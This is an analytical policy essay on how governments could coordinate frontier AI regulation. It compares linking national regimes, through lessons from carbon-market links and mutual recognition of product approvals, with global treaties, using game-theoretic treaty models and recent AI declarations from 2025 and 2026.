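Partners can prevent oversupply with a binding agreement on caps. Green, Sterner and Wagner think that a few governments could manage this, but that as more join, it soon becomes almost as hard as reaching a global agreement. If they are right, linking is an alternative to a global treaty mainly while the group is small. They also think linking restrains governments, because one that changes its cap has to answer to its partners. They favour linking gradually, starting with rich countries whose costs are similar.

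### Europe's surplus of allowances

The first years of the EU carbon market are the best-known case of loose caps in a shared market. From 2005 to 2007, each member state largely set its own cap, and the EU's cap was the sum of these. Governments worried about costs and had poor data on past emissions, and together they issued far too many allowances. The price dropped sharply in April 2006, when traders realized how large the surplus was.

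It is hard to know how much of this was opportunism, because bad data could have produced a surplus even if every government had been trying to set a strict cap. The next round, from 2008 to 2012, gives a better clue. Ranson and Stavins compared the caps that member states proposed with the final caps, and found that poorer countries tended to propose much higher caps than they ended up accepting. These countries could generally cut emissions more cheaply, which puts them in B's position. Some of their proposals may have been opening bids, but someone still had to negotiate them down.

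The European Commission received more authority to adjust national caps after the trial period, and according to D'Amato and Valentini a 2009 directive strengthened its control over the EU-wide total. This stopped each government from deciding for itself how much to add to the common supply, but it did not end the surplus of allowances. By September 2013 allowances cost about €4, which Ranson and Stavins attribute mainly to the long recession. No world body has similar powers, so governments that link outside the EU have to write any such limits into their agreements, as Britain has done by promising a cap at least as ambitious as the EU's.

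An AI licensing regime has no cap, but a regulator could be generous with licences in the same way. A country that earns fees and attracts offices by licensing models its partners must admit would get most of the benefit from each approval and bear only part of the risk. Its partners might also take longer to notice than carbon traders did. Traders discovered Europe's surplus of allowances within about 16 months, and the falling price made it public, but no price would fall if a regulator approved unsafe models.

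### Why governments linked anyway

Despite these problems, governments kept making links. By September 2013, carbon markets were operating or scheduled in 36 countries, and Ranson and Stavins found that most of these markets had established or proposed at least one international link. They take this as evidence that governments expected to gain more than they lost. There were too few links for statistical analysis, so they checked each possible motive against the pattern of links.

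Small markets seem to have wanted more buyers and sellers, since nearly all of the smallest independent markets had taken steps to link. Sellers wanted revenue, and the owners of Clean Development Mechanism projects earned $9.5 billion to $13.5 billion from credits between 2007 and 2011.

Losing control did not seem to deter governments from linking. In the great majority of cases, the government that linked contributed less than 10 percent of the combined cap, so it accepted a price that others would largely determine. Only two governments would have contributed more than 35 percent. California would have contributed 87 percent of the cap in its planned joint market with Québec, and the EU about 75 percent in a planned one with Australia.

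This evidence supports linking independent markets less strongly than it appears to. In many of the decisions that Ranson and Stavins counted, countries were joining the EU market or states were joining the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Those members adopted a common design from the start, and in the EU a central authority could overrule their caps. Ranson and Stavins thought links were more achievable than a strong treaty, but they doubted that separate links would grow into a broad coalition, and doubted even more that such a coalition would set strict caps.

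### Governments that left

Ranson and Stavins also noted that governments could easily leave linked markets. In 2011 Governor Chris Christie took New Jersey out of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative by executive order, without a vote in the legislature. The exit removed allowances for 21 million short tons from a market with a cap of 150 million. Those allowances were worth less than the auction floor of $1.89 each, or under $40 million in total, so the market could absorb the loss fairly easily. New Jersey rejoined in 2020 under a different governor.

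Australia withdrew from its planned link with the EU before it began. It had agreed that its companies could use EU allowances from 2014, with a two-way link to follow in 2018. In return, it gave up a planned price floor and cut the share of emissions that companies could cover with UN credits from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. Tony Abbott won the September 2013 election on a promise to abolish carbon pricing, and parliament repealed the scheme the following July. The repeal also ended a proposed link with New Zealand.

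The EU also partly delinked when it shut out new Clean Development Mechanism projects in China and India, the two countries that had produced 68 percent of all the credits. Registrations of new projects had grown for most of the years since 2004 but fell almost to zero in 2013. Low European prices also contributed, but the collapse shows how much a seller can come to depend on one buyer's rules.

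Ontario's exit was the most disruptive. The province joined the California–Québec market on 1 January 2018. Doug Ford won the provincial election that June after promising to scrap carbon pricing, and on 15 June he announced that Ontario would leave. California and Québec blocked transfers from Ontario accounts the same day. On 3 July Ontario revoked its trading rules. The linking agreement called for a departing partner to try to give a year's notice and to leave at the end of a compliance period (the span of years for which each company settles its emissions as one total), but Ontario did neither.

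Allowances that had already moved into Californian or Québec accounts remained valid, even if Ontario had issued them. Ontario cancelled those still in its own accounts and compensated only some of the owners. The American trading firm Koch Supply & Trading had spent about $30 million at a joint auction in May and got nothing back. It brought a claim against Canada under the North American trade agreement, but in 2024 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction.

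### What an exit clause can do

An exit clause can set a notice period and settle in advance which allowances remain valid, but both of the obvious rules for allowances have drawbacks. Suppose traders expect the link between A and B to end and prices to return to 60 in A and 20 in B. If each government will honour only the allowances it issued, traders will pay more for A's allowances than for B's, and the common price will break down well before the link ends. If each government will honour whatever is in its own accounts on the last day, everyone has a reason to move allowances into A. A would then leave the link with a large surplus, and its cap would have little effect for years.

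California and Québec avoided such a rush by freezing transfers at once, which protected their market but hurt companies in Ontario. A long notice period would have given those companies time to plan, but it would also have let traders move allowances before the link ended. One possible compromise is to limit transfers during the notice period and have the receiving government later issue fewer new allowances to offset those that came in.

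No clause in a linking agreement can make a government keep a policy that it won an election by opposing. The penalties that deter governments from leaving are probably those outside the carbon market. Eastern European governments that disliked their caps stayed in the EU market because leaving it would have meant leaving the EU. If a British government ended its link with the EU market, British exports would again face the EU's carbon charge. New Jersey and Ontario had no comparable benefit to lose when they left their linked markets.

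### Links made and ended by December 2026

The table counts years from the first formal step. For most links, that step was a law, an agreement or a public commitment. For Switzerland it was the start of talks, and for Washington it was the opening of a market designed for linking.

| Link | First step | In effect | Years | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Operating |
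| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative | 2005 | 2009 | 4 | Operating; some members have left and returned |
| Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein with the EU | 2007 | 2008 | 1 | Operating as part of the EU market |
| California and Québec | 2012 | 2014 | 2 | Operating |
| Australia and the EU | 2012 | Never | – | Abandoned |
| Switzerland and the EU | 2011 | 2020 | 9 | Operating |
| Ontario with California and Québec | 2017 | 2018 | Under 1 | Ended after about six months |
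| Washington with California and Québec | 2023 | Expected 2027 | About 4 | Agreement signed |
| Britain and the EU | 2025 | Target 2028 | Under 3 | Negotiations finished |

The first three rows describe markets that became one system. The remaining rows include four links that governments negotiated between separately run markets before 2020. Two of those are still operating, and the other two failed, each after a change of government. Four cases are too few for a reliable failure rate.

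Carbon markets have spread much faster than links between them. In 2014, Green, Sterner and Wagner cited a World Bank estimate that about 7 percent of world emissions were under some kind of carbon cap. By 2024, emissions trading covered roughly a fifth, according to World Bank figures cited by Aspelund (2025). Most of that growth came from China's national market, which has no link with any other.

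Links between separately run carbon markets cover only roughly 3 percent of world emissions, most of it from the EU. The EU's market covers a little over 1 billion tonnes a year, California's and Québec's together cover about a third of a billion, and Switzerland's is tiny, while world emissions exceed 50 billion tonnes. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero describes the coming link between Britain and the EU as the world's largest linked carbon market. Adding Britain and Washington State would raise the linked share by less than half a percentage point.

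## How a global agreement is made and kept

A global agreement could include the countries that links have left out, but it has to pass through more stages than a link before it binds anyone. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, completed all of these stages but had trouble at nearly every one.

### From mandate to breach

Governments begin with a mandate, a decision about what they will negotiate, who will take on duties and by when. The mandate for the Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed on in Berlin in 1995, exempted developing countries from new commitments, so China would have no emission limit regardless of how the talks went.

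Governments usually negotiate global agreements by consensus, which lets a reluctant government hold out for easier terms. At Kyoto, the EU promised to cut emissions 8 percent below 1990 levels, the United States 7 percent and Japan 6 percent, while Australia won permission to increase its own by 8 percent.

Signing a treaty doesn't normally make it binding. A state must also ratify it, often with its legislature's consent. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. The US government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 the year before against joining a treaty of that kind.

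A treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold unless Russia ratified it, and it took effect only in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

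Members then have to check on each other and respond to breaches. Under Kyoto, governments reported their own emissions and teams of experts reviewed the reports. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. A country could also leave the agreement. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and avoided the penalty.

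The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 handled breaches much better. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) signed it to end the hunting of seals at sea, which had nearly wiped them out. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, part of a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes how it worked. Officials of each country could board and search the others' ships. Canada and Japan, which gave up the most, received a share of the Russian and American harvest, set at 15 percent in a 1957 version. If a country broke the rules and the members couldn't agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice, and the whole treaty would end nine months later. Each country had a reason to comply because all four would have lost if the treaty ended.

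Treaties are not always slower than links. The Kyoto Protocol took about ten years from the decision to negotiate it until it took effect, roughly as long as Switzerland's link with the EU. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took less than four years and came into force in January 1989.

Negotiators can also start with a framework treaty that sets general duties and add stricter protocols later. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives the example of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, whose members adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012. The protocol took effect in 2018, and six years is a long time given how fast AI changes. The paper also warns that treaty talks are expensive and can end with no treaty or an unworkable one.

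### Why a stable agreement may have only four members

There is no world government to make states join treaties. The economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would last if states joined only when they benefited. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. He reached a similar result with very little mathematics in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

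Suppose each of 100 identical states can choose whether to abate its pollution. Abating costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will abate alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. If all 100 abate, each pays 3.5 for a benefit of 100 and is 96.5 better off.

| States that abate | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
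| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 99 | 95.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – |

In Barrett's model, the members of a treaty decide together whether to abate. Three members would lose by abating, so a treaty needs at least four to have any effect. If one of the four left, the other three would stop abating, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because a fifth member would get 1.5 and an outsider already gets 4 without abating. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the standard names for these conditions. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

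A treaty with all 100 states fails the first condition because a state that leaves gets 99 instead of 96.5. The others could threaten to stop abating in response, but each would lose 95.5 by doing so, and the leaver knows they wouldn't. So the treaty shrinks until the threat becomes believable, which happens when the number of members is the first whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 3.5, so the treaty has four members. The 100 states together then gain 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4 percent.

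The limit is still four members even when governments deal with each other year after year and can retaliate against cheating. Suppose a member cheats for a year and then makes amends by abating while the others take a year off. Each of the others gets 1 in that year. If they forgave the cheat and all abated, each would get the number of members minus 3.5. With four members that is 0.5, so they would rather punish. With five it is 1.5, so they would rather forgive, and a state that expects forgiveness will cheat.

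Barrett's model allows large treaties only when they achieve little. If abating cost 99.5 instead of 3.5, all 100 states would join and each would gain 0.5. This may explain why so many treaties have large memberships and weak obligations.

Barrett's model is also relevant to an old argument about whether treaties need penalties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that states mostly obey the treaties they join, even without the threat of sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states obey because they promise so little. Barrett assumed that every member obeys perfectly, and the stable treaty still had only four members. International law obliges states to keep the treaties they join, but not to join any. Canada's exit from Kyoto shows how little a penalty for cheating can do when members can leave without penalty.

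Real states are not identical, and they can abate a little or a lot. *Formation of international environmental agreements* cites a result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that the limit is also four under the cost and benefit curves economists most often assume. With unequal states, Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large treaties can be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little. These results all come from mathematical models, so the exact limit of four is less reliable than the reason for it.

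That reason is less discouraging for AI than for climate change. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation as long as each can see what the other does. Only a few states host frontier developers, so a treaty between the United States and China could cover a great deal of frontier training without a hundred other members. But a treaty among two or three countries would have about as many members as a link, so much of the supposed difference between the two routes disappears. A treaty would still commit both governments to a common obligation, while a link lets each accept the other's rules and change its own.

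### Entry thresholds and trade measures

Treaty designers have tried to change the payoffs that keep states out. An entry threshold looks like the simplest way, but Barrett thinks that in most treaties it helps states coordinate and does not deter free riding. If the treaty in the example took effect only after all 100 states had ratified it, any state that refused would get 0 instead of 96.5. But once 99 states have ratified, the last can refuse and count on them to lower the threshold rather than give up 95.5 each.

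A threshold works better with a trade measure. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.05. The first state to join would lose most of its trade and gain very little. As membership grows, members lose less trade and outsiders lose more. With 74 members a state is still slightly better off outside, but with 75 it is better off joining. Once every other state has joined, a state that stays out gets 94.05 instead of 96.5.

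If the treaty also takes effect only at 75 ratifications, a state risks nothing by ratifying early. Either too few others follow and it has no obligations, or enough do and it wants to be a member anyway. The numbers are invented, but they show why the treaty needs both the trade ban and the threshold. The trade ban alone would frighten off the first members, and without the ban nobody would believe that the threshold would be reached.

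The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used both trade restrictions and payments. It took effect once 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members may not trade the chemicals with non-members, and the ban extends to products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A 1990 revision added a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs. Nearly every country has joined. Barrett (1998) points out that the Kyoto Protocol resembled Montreal in several ways but lacked the trade sanctions that made staying out expensive.

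The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than climate change. The FAO chapter reports a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion for $21 billion in costs. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion. It had already banned the chemicals in aerosol cans in the late 1970s. The chapter suggests that the protocol may have achieved little more than countries would have achieved separately.

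That probably understates the Montreal Protocol's effect. Barrett (1998) agrees that rich countries would have banned the chemicals anyway, but they also had to bring in poorer countries and stop factories from moving outside the treaty. The fund and the trade ban were aimed at those problems. Montreal is good evidence that payments and trade measures can bring more countries into an agreement when a core group already wants to act. It is much weaker evidence that they can create that core group, which for frontier AI would have to include a US administration that wants less regulation.

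Governments have since reused the design. The Kigali Amendment, added to the protocol in 2016, phases down a family of powerful greenhouse gases, and its ban on trade with outsiders begins in 2033 if at least 70 states have ratified. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article from New Zealand's Institute of Directors (IoD), credits this structure for the amendment's strong support from both parties in the US Senate. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalized trade ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster. But countries with open economies may be more willing to join treaties anyway, which weakens the evidence that trade measures sped up ratification.

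Stronger trade measures are harder to use because members have to give up trade they value. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that tough trade restrictions for climate change would be credible or legitimate, and proposed splitting the problem into separate agreements on individual gases. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals affected a narrow set of products, but frontier AI is becoming part of most software, so cutting off a country that stays outside an AI treaty would cost members much more.

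### Bargaining over one price

In a 2014 article, *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed that climate negotiators agree on a single minimum carbon price rather than individual emission cuts. Each country would charge the price at home and keep the revenue. Negotiators would have to agree on only one number, instead of 100 separate targets for 100 countries, with every government arguing for an easy target for itself.

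A common price also gives governments a self-interested reason to support strong commitments, when self-interest would normally lead them to make weak ones. Suppose the 100 identical states now choose how much to abate. Each further unit costs 1 more than the last, and each unit still gives every state a benefit of 1. A state that sets a price only for itself will choose 1, because it gains only 1 from each unit it abates. If it votes on a price that everyone must charge, it will choose 100, because a higher price raises its own costs but also makes the 99 other states abate more.

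The argument runs into difficulty when countries are unequal. In the earlier example of markets A and B, a unit of emissions does 60 of damage in A and 20 in B. A would like a common price of 180 and B would like 30. The best price for the two together is 80, but B does better with no agreement than with any common price, because it would do most of the abating and suffer less of the damage. At 80, B loses 1,600 compared with separate policies and A gains 3,500. A could pay B to agree, but then they would have to negotiate two numbers, the price and the payment, instead of one.

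Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, two French economists, objected in 2015 that a carbon price is hard to enforce. A government can charge the agreed price and quietly cut its other fuel taxes or subsidize its heavy industry, much as governments in Godal and Holtsmark's model undo the effects of trading. A common price also gives states no reason to join. Weitzman showed what states would vote for if the result bound them all, but the free riders Barrett described would not take part in the vote.

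Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a carbon price, since the proposed levies differ in unit and purpose. Governments might still find it easier to agree on one compute threshold for mandatory testing than on a separate compute allowance for each country. They would have the same trouble checking that the tests were real.

### How well treaties have worked

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and until recently nobody had collected the evidence on whether they work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did so in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman explains the method in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, 82 of which gave enough detail for a combined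 statistical analysis. The team included only studies of treaties among more than two countries, so the results do not compare these treaties with bilateral links.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign to look good and face few consequences afterwards.

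*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed less effective when more countries negotiated them. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said the more successful treaties were those negotiated by fewer than about five countries. This is close to Barrett's figure of four, although that may be a coincidence.

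The effects were largest around the time of signing and much smaller after ratification, and the team found none from entry into force. Poirier suspects that the negotiations, with their publicity and contacts between officials, may change behaviour more than the law that follows. If so, a declaration that never becomes law could still change behaviour for a while.

These results give reason to doubt that an AI treaty built on reporting and oversight alone would work. They are somewhat more encouraging for a treaty that controls access to markets, since it would look more like a trade agreement. They don't prove that environmental or security treaties can't work. Countries choose which treaties to join, often because they already have a problem, and trade flows are much easier to measure than wars that didn't happen.

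### What governments have signed on AI

No treaty yet limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have agreed on declarations but no binding limits.

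Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a September 2026 declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway and Finland headed the list of signatories, which also included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. They call on others to act but take on no duties themselves. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

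Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text on the Dutch government's website, lists nine governments and nine companies, while press reports counted six governments and ten companies. The governments listed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

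The Paris declaration commits its signatories to more than the September call does. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but don't promise to do either. The text contains no risk limits, inspections or penalties.

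The signatories also commit to follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A developer's duties under the declaration would therefore depend partly on national law, and a government could do its part by recognizing another country's standard. In that respect, the declaration could support either links between national regimes or a future treaty equally well.

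The declaration's largest gap is the absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta from its signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government did not. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, writes that the declaration remains open to new signatures and that nobody has explained how its commitments will be enforced.

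On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His call is not binding, and member states have not given him a mandate to open treaty talks. Agreeing on a treaty within a year would be very fast, though another declaration would be quite feasible in that time.

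Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for it: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion, but the compact has no text or signatories yet. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris declaration, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

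Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact fails, Britain will have to start on its domestic rules later than it could have. That would delay linking, because a country without a licensing law has no licences for a partner to accept.

Private groups have gone further than any government. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's heaviest duties, and would move AI chips into declared facilities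 that inspectors could monitor. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The draft lets members act against any state that endangers the ban, including non-members. They may start with measures such as trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, use cyber operations or military force. The agreement would be much stricter than anything governments have signed, and it starts with the two countries missing from both the September call and the Paris declaration. The institute acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

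## How regulators recognize each other's approvals

An AI licence would be a judgement about a particular model, so it would be more like the approval of a medicine or an aircraft than like a carbon allowance. Governments have accepted each other's product approvals for decades, and that record is probably a better guide to linking national AI rules than carbon markets are.

### Three depths of recognition

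A regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's tests, a foreign authority's approval or a foreign country's rules. Each requires more trust than the one before.

Accepting each other's tests is the least demanding form of recognition. For example, an American laboratory might test a radio against EU rules, and the EU would then let the radio in without testing it again. The EU keeps all its rules and trusts only that the laboratory is competent and knows what EU law requires. Most "mutual recognition agreements" are of this kind. A 2016 study for the OECD, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans), counted more than 130 recognition agreements, most often for telecoms equipment, electronics and inspections of medicine factories.

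A regulator that accepts a foreign approval relies on another authority's judgement, for example that an aircraft design is safe. The two authorities may weigh the same test results differently.

Accepting foreign rules as equivalent is the broadest form of recognition, because any product legal in one country can then be sold in the other. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two such arrangements for goods, the EU's internal market and one between Australia and New Zealand. Since a 1979 court ruling, an EU country can block a product that is legal in another only if the product would weaken its protection of health, safety, consumers or the environment. Australia and New Zealand assume that their rules are equivalent and list the exceptions, which include road vehicles, gas appliances and hazardous substances.

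Both arrangements also use common rules and shared institutions. Pelkmans concluded in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services* that mutual recognition alone had contributed only modestly to free movement in the EU.

### The steps of an agreement

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2016) describes mutual recognition as always "managed", meaning that the exporting country takes on duties and the importing country sets aside its own rules only while the agreed conditions hold. The 1998 EU-US agreement is a good example of how governments write those conditions, because they copied its legal form in many later agreements.

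Governments first settle which products and laws the agreement covers. This can take a lot of work. The 1998 annex on medical devices had a 21-page table of device types, probably because the two sides regulated low-risk devices differently.

Before two regulators accept each other's approvals or rules, each must find the other's system equivalent to its own. They can skip this step if their agreement covers only laboratory tests.

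Next, each government designates the laboratories or agencies on its territory that may carry out assessments, and the other government adds them to a list. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 of them for telecoms equipment.

The authorities also audit each other, usually during a trial period before recognition starts. They may inspect factories together, train each other's staff and compare reports. Some audits continue afterwards, and the United States regularly asks for new checks of telecoms laboratories.

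A safeguard clause lets an authority act alone if it suspects danger. Under the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, one jurisdiction can temporarily ban a product. Ministers must then decide whether a common standard should apply, and a two-thirds majority can impose one. Jurisdictions often banned consumer products without starting that process, which made the bans unenforceable.

Finally, an authority can remove a laboratory from the list, suspend recognition for a whole sector or end the agreement. Governments don't always take these steps when recognition fails. The EU and the United States never formally suspended or ended the 1998 annex on electrical safety, although it never worked.

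### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The two sides negotiated for four years, with strong support from business. A group of chief executives campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and estimates of the savings went above $1.5 billion. The agreement had six annexes, each covering one sector.

| Annex | Planned trial period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
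| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Defunct by 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | In operation from November 2017, after an amendment |

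By 2003 the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was meant to help. That estimate excludes boats, for which Correia de Brito and colleagues had no trade figures. Telecoms was one of the easier sectors because manufacturers sold worldwide and increasingly followed international standards.

An annex could be in operation but of little use. American boat builders, for example, already had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers and showed little interest in having American certifiers designated. The boat annex covered only safety, and it fell out of use after the EU added limits on noise and emissions.

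The electrical safety annex failed because of a dispute with OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Fifteen EU countries submitted applications for laboratories to be approved. The applications were largely in languages other than English, and the EU had hardly reviewed them. OSHA rejected several as incomplete. It also insisted on inspecting laboratories itself, although the annex required it to rely on European authorities for inspections, and from October 2000 it charged a fee. The European Commission thought this broke the letter and the spirit of the agreement.

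OSHA had little reason to compromise. The EU already let manufacturers declare for themselves that most electrical goods met its rules, so American exporters would have gained little from the annex. The American electrical industry opposed the annex because OSHA's requirements protected it from foreign competitors. European exporters stood to gain, but OSHA would have had to do the extra work and take the blame for any unsafe product.

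The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, had a similar complaint. One of its officials said the agency had refused to compromise its duty to protect health for the sake of the trade balance. The agency also said it had too little money for the extra work. Trade negotiators had promised recognition on behalf of agencies that didn't want to give it.

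### Nineteen years to accept medicine inspections

The medicines annex covered only manufacturing inspections, which check, for example, that a factory keeps its equipment clean and its records accurate. Each side still decided for itself whether a medicine was safe and effective. Even so, the FDA thought it had to examine the laws, organization and practices of every EU country, and the authorities never finished the planned trial.

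The EU and the US tried again in May 2014 to agree on recognizing each other's inspections of drug manufacturing. According to Pink Sheet's *EU, US Finally Agree On Mutual Recognition Of GMP Inspections*, the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of national inspectorates. The trade magazine PharmTech reports that the two sides also ran joint inspections, shared work and met regularly to discuss plans and results. Pink Sheet reported that a separate agreement in August 2017 let the FDA send inspection reports to European authorities without blacking out companies' confidential information.

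The EU had to assess only the FDA, while the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries. Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight of those authorities. According to the European Medicines Agency's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*, the FDA had never before recognized another country's inspectorate. The agreement would have lapsed if the FDA had not recognized the other 20 authorities by 15 July 2019. It recognized the last, Slovakia's, four days before the deadline. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reported that the whole assessment took five years.

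Recognition of inspections therefore began 19 years after the original signature and took 21 years to include every EU country. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026. The working agreement still excludes human vaccines and products made from human plasma, and both sides keep the right to inspect on each other's territory at any time.

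Progress became easier once the agreement worked. Since July 2019, companies importing human medicines from the United States have not had to repeat batch tests in the EU if they verify that the manufacturer did them. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries on a case-by-case basis. The United States now has similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

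### Aircraft approvals and the Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer needs approval for a new aircraft design from its home authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. The other authority then validates that approval, normally without repeating the whole certification, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). In September 2017 the two agencies signed a revision of their safety agreement under which each would accept more of the other's approvals without any technical review. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* calls this a risk-based approach, which lets an authority focus on designs that need a closer look.

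Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a weakness in this system. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own engineers when it certified the aircraft, and EASA had relied on the FAA when it validated that certification, so errors at Boeing got past both authorities.

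EASA suspended flights of the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service* reports that EASA then did its own analysis, flight tests and simulator tests rather than leave the repair to the FAA. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, and required similar changes, including new MCAS software and pilot training. Broderick's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* adds that EASA secured further safety improvements for the whole MAX family and that the larger 737-10 would face extra scrutiny.

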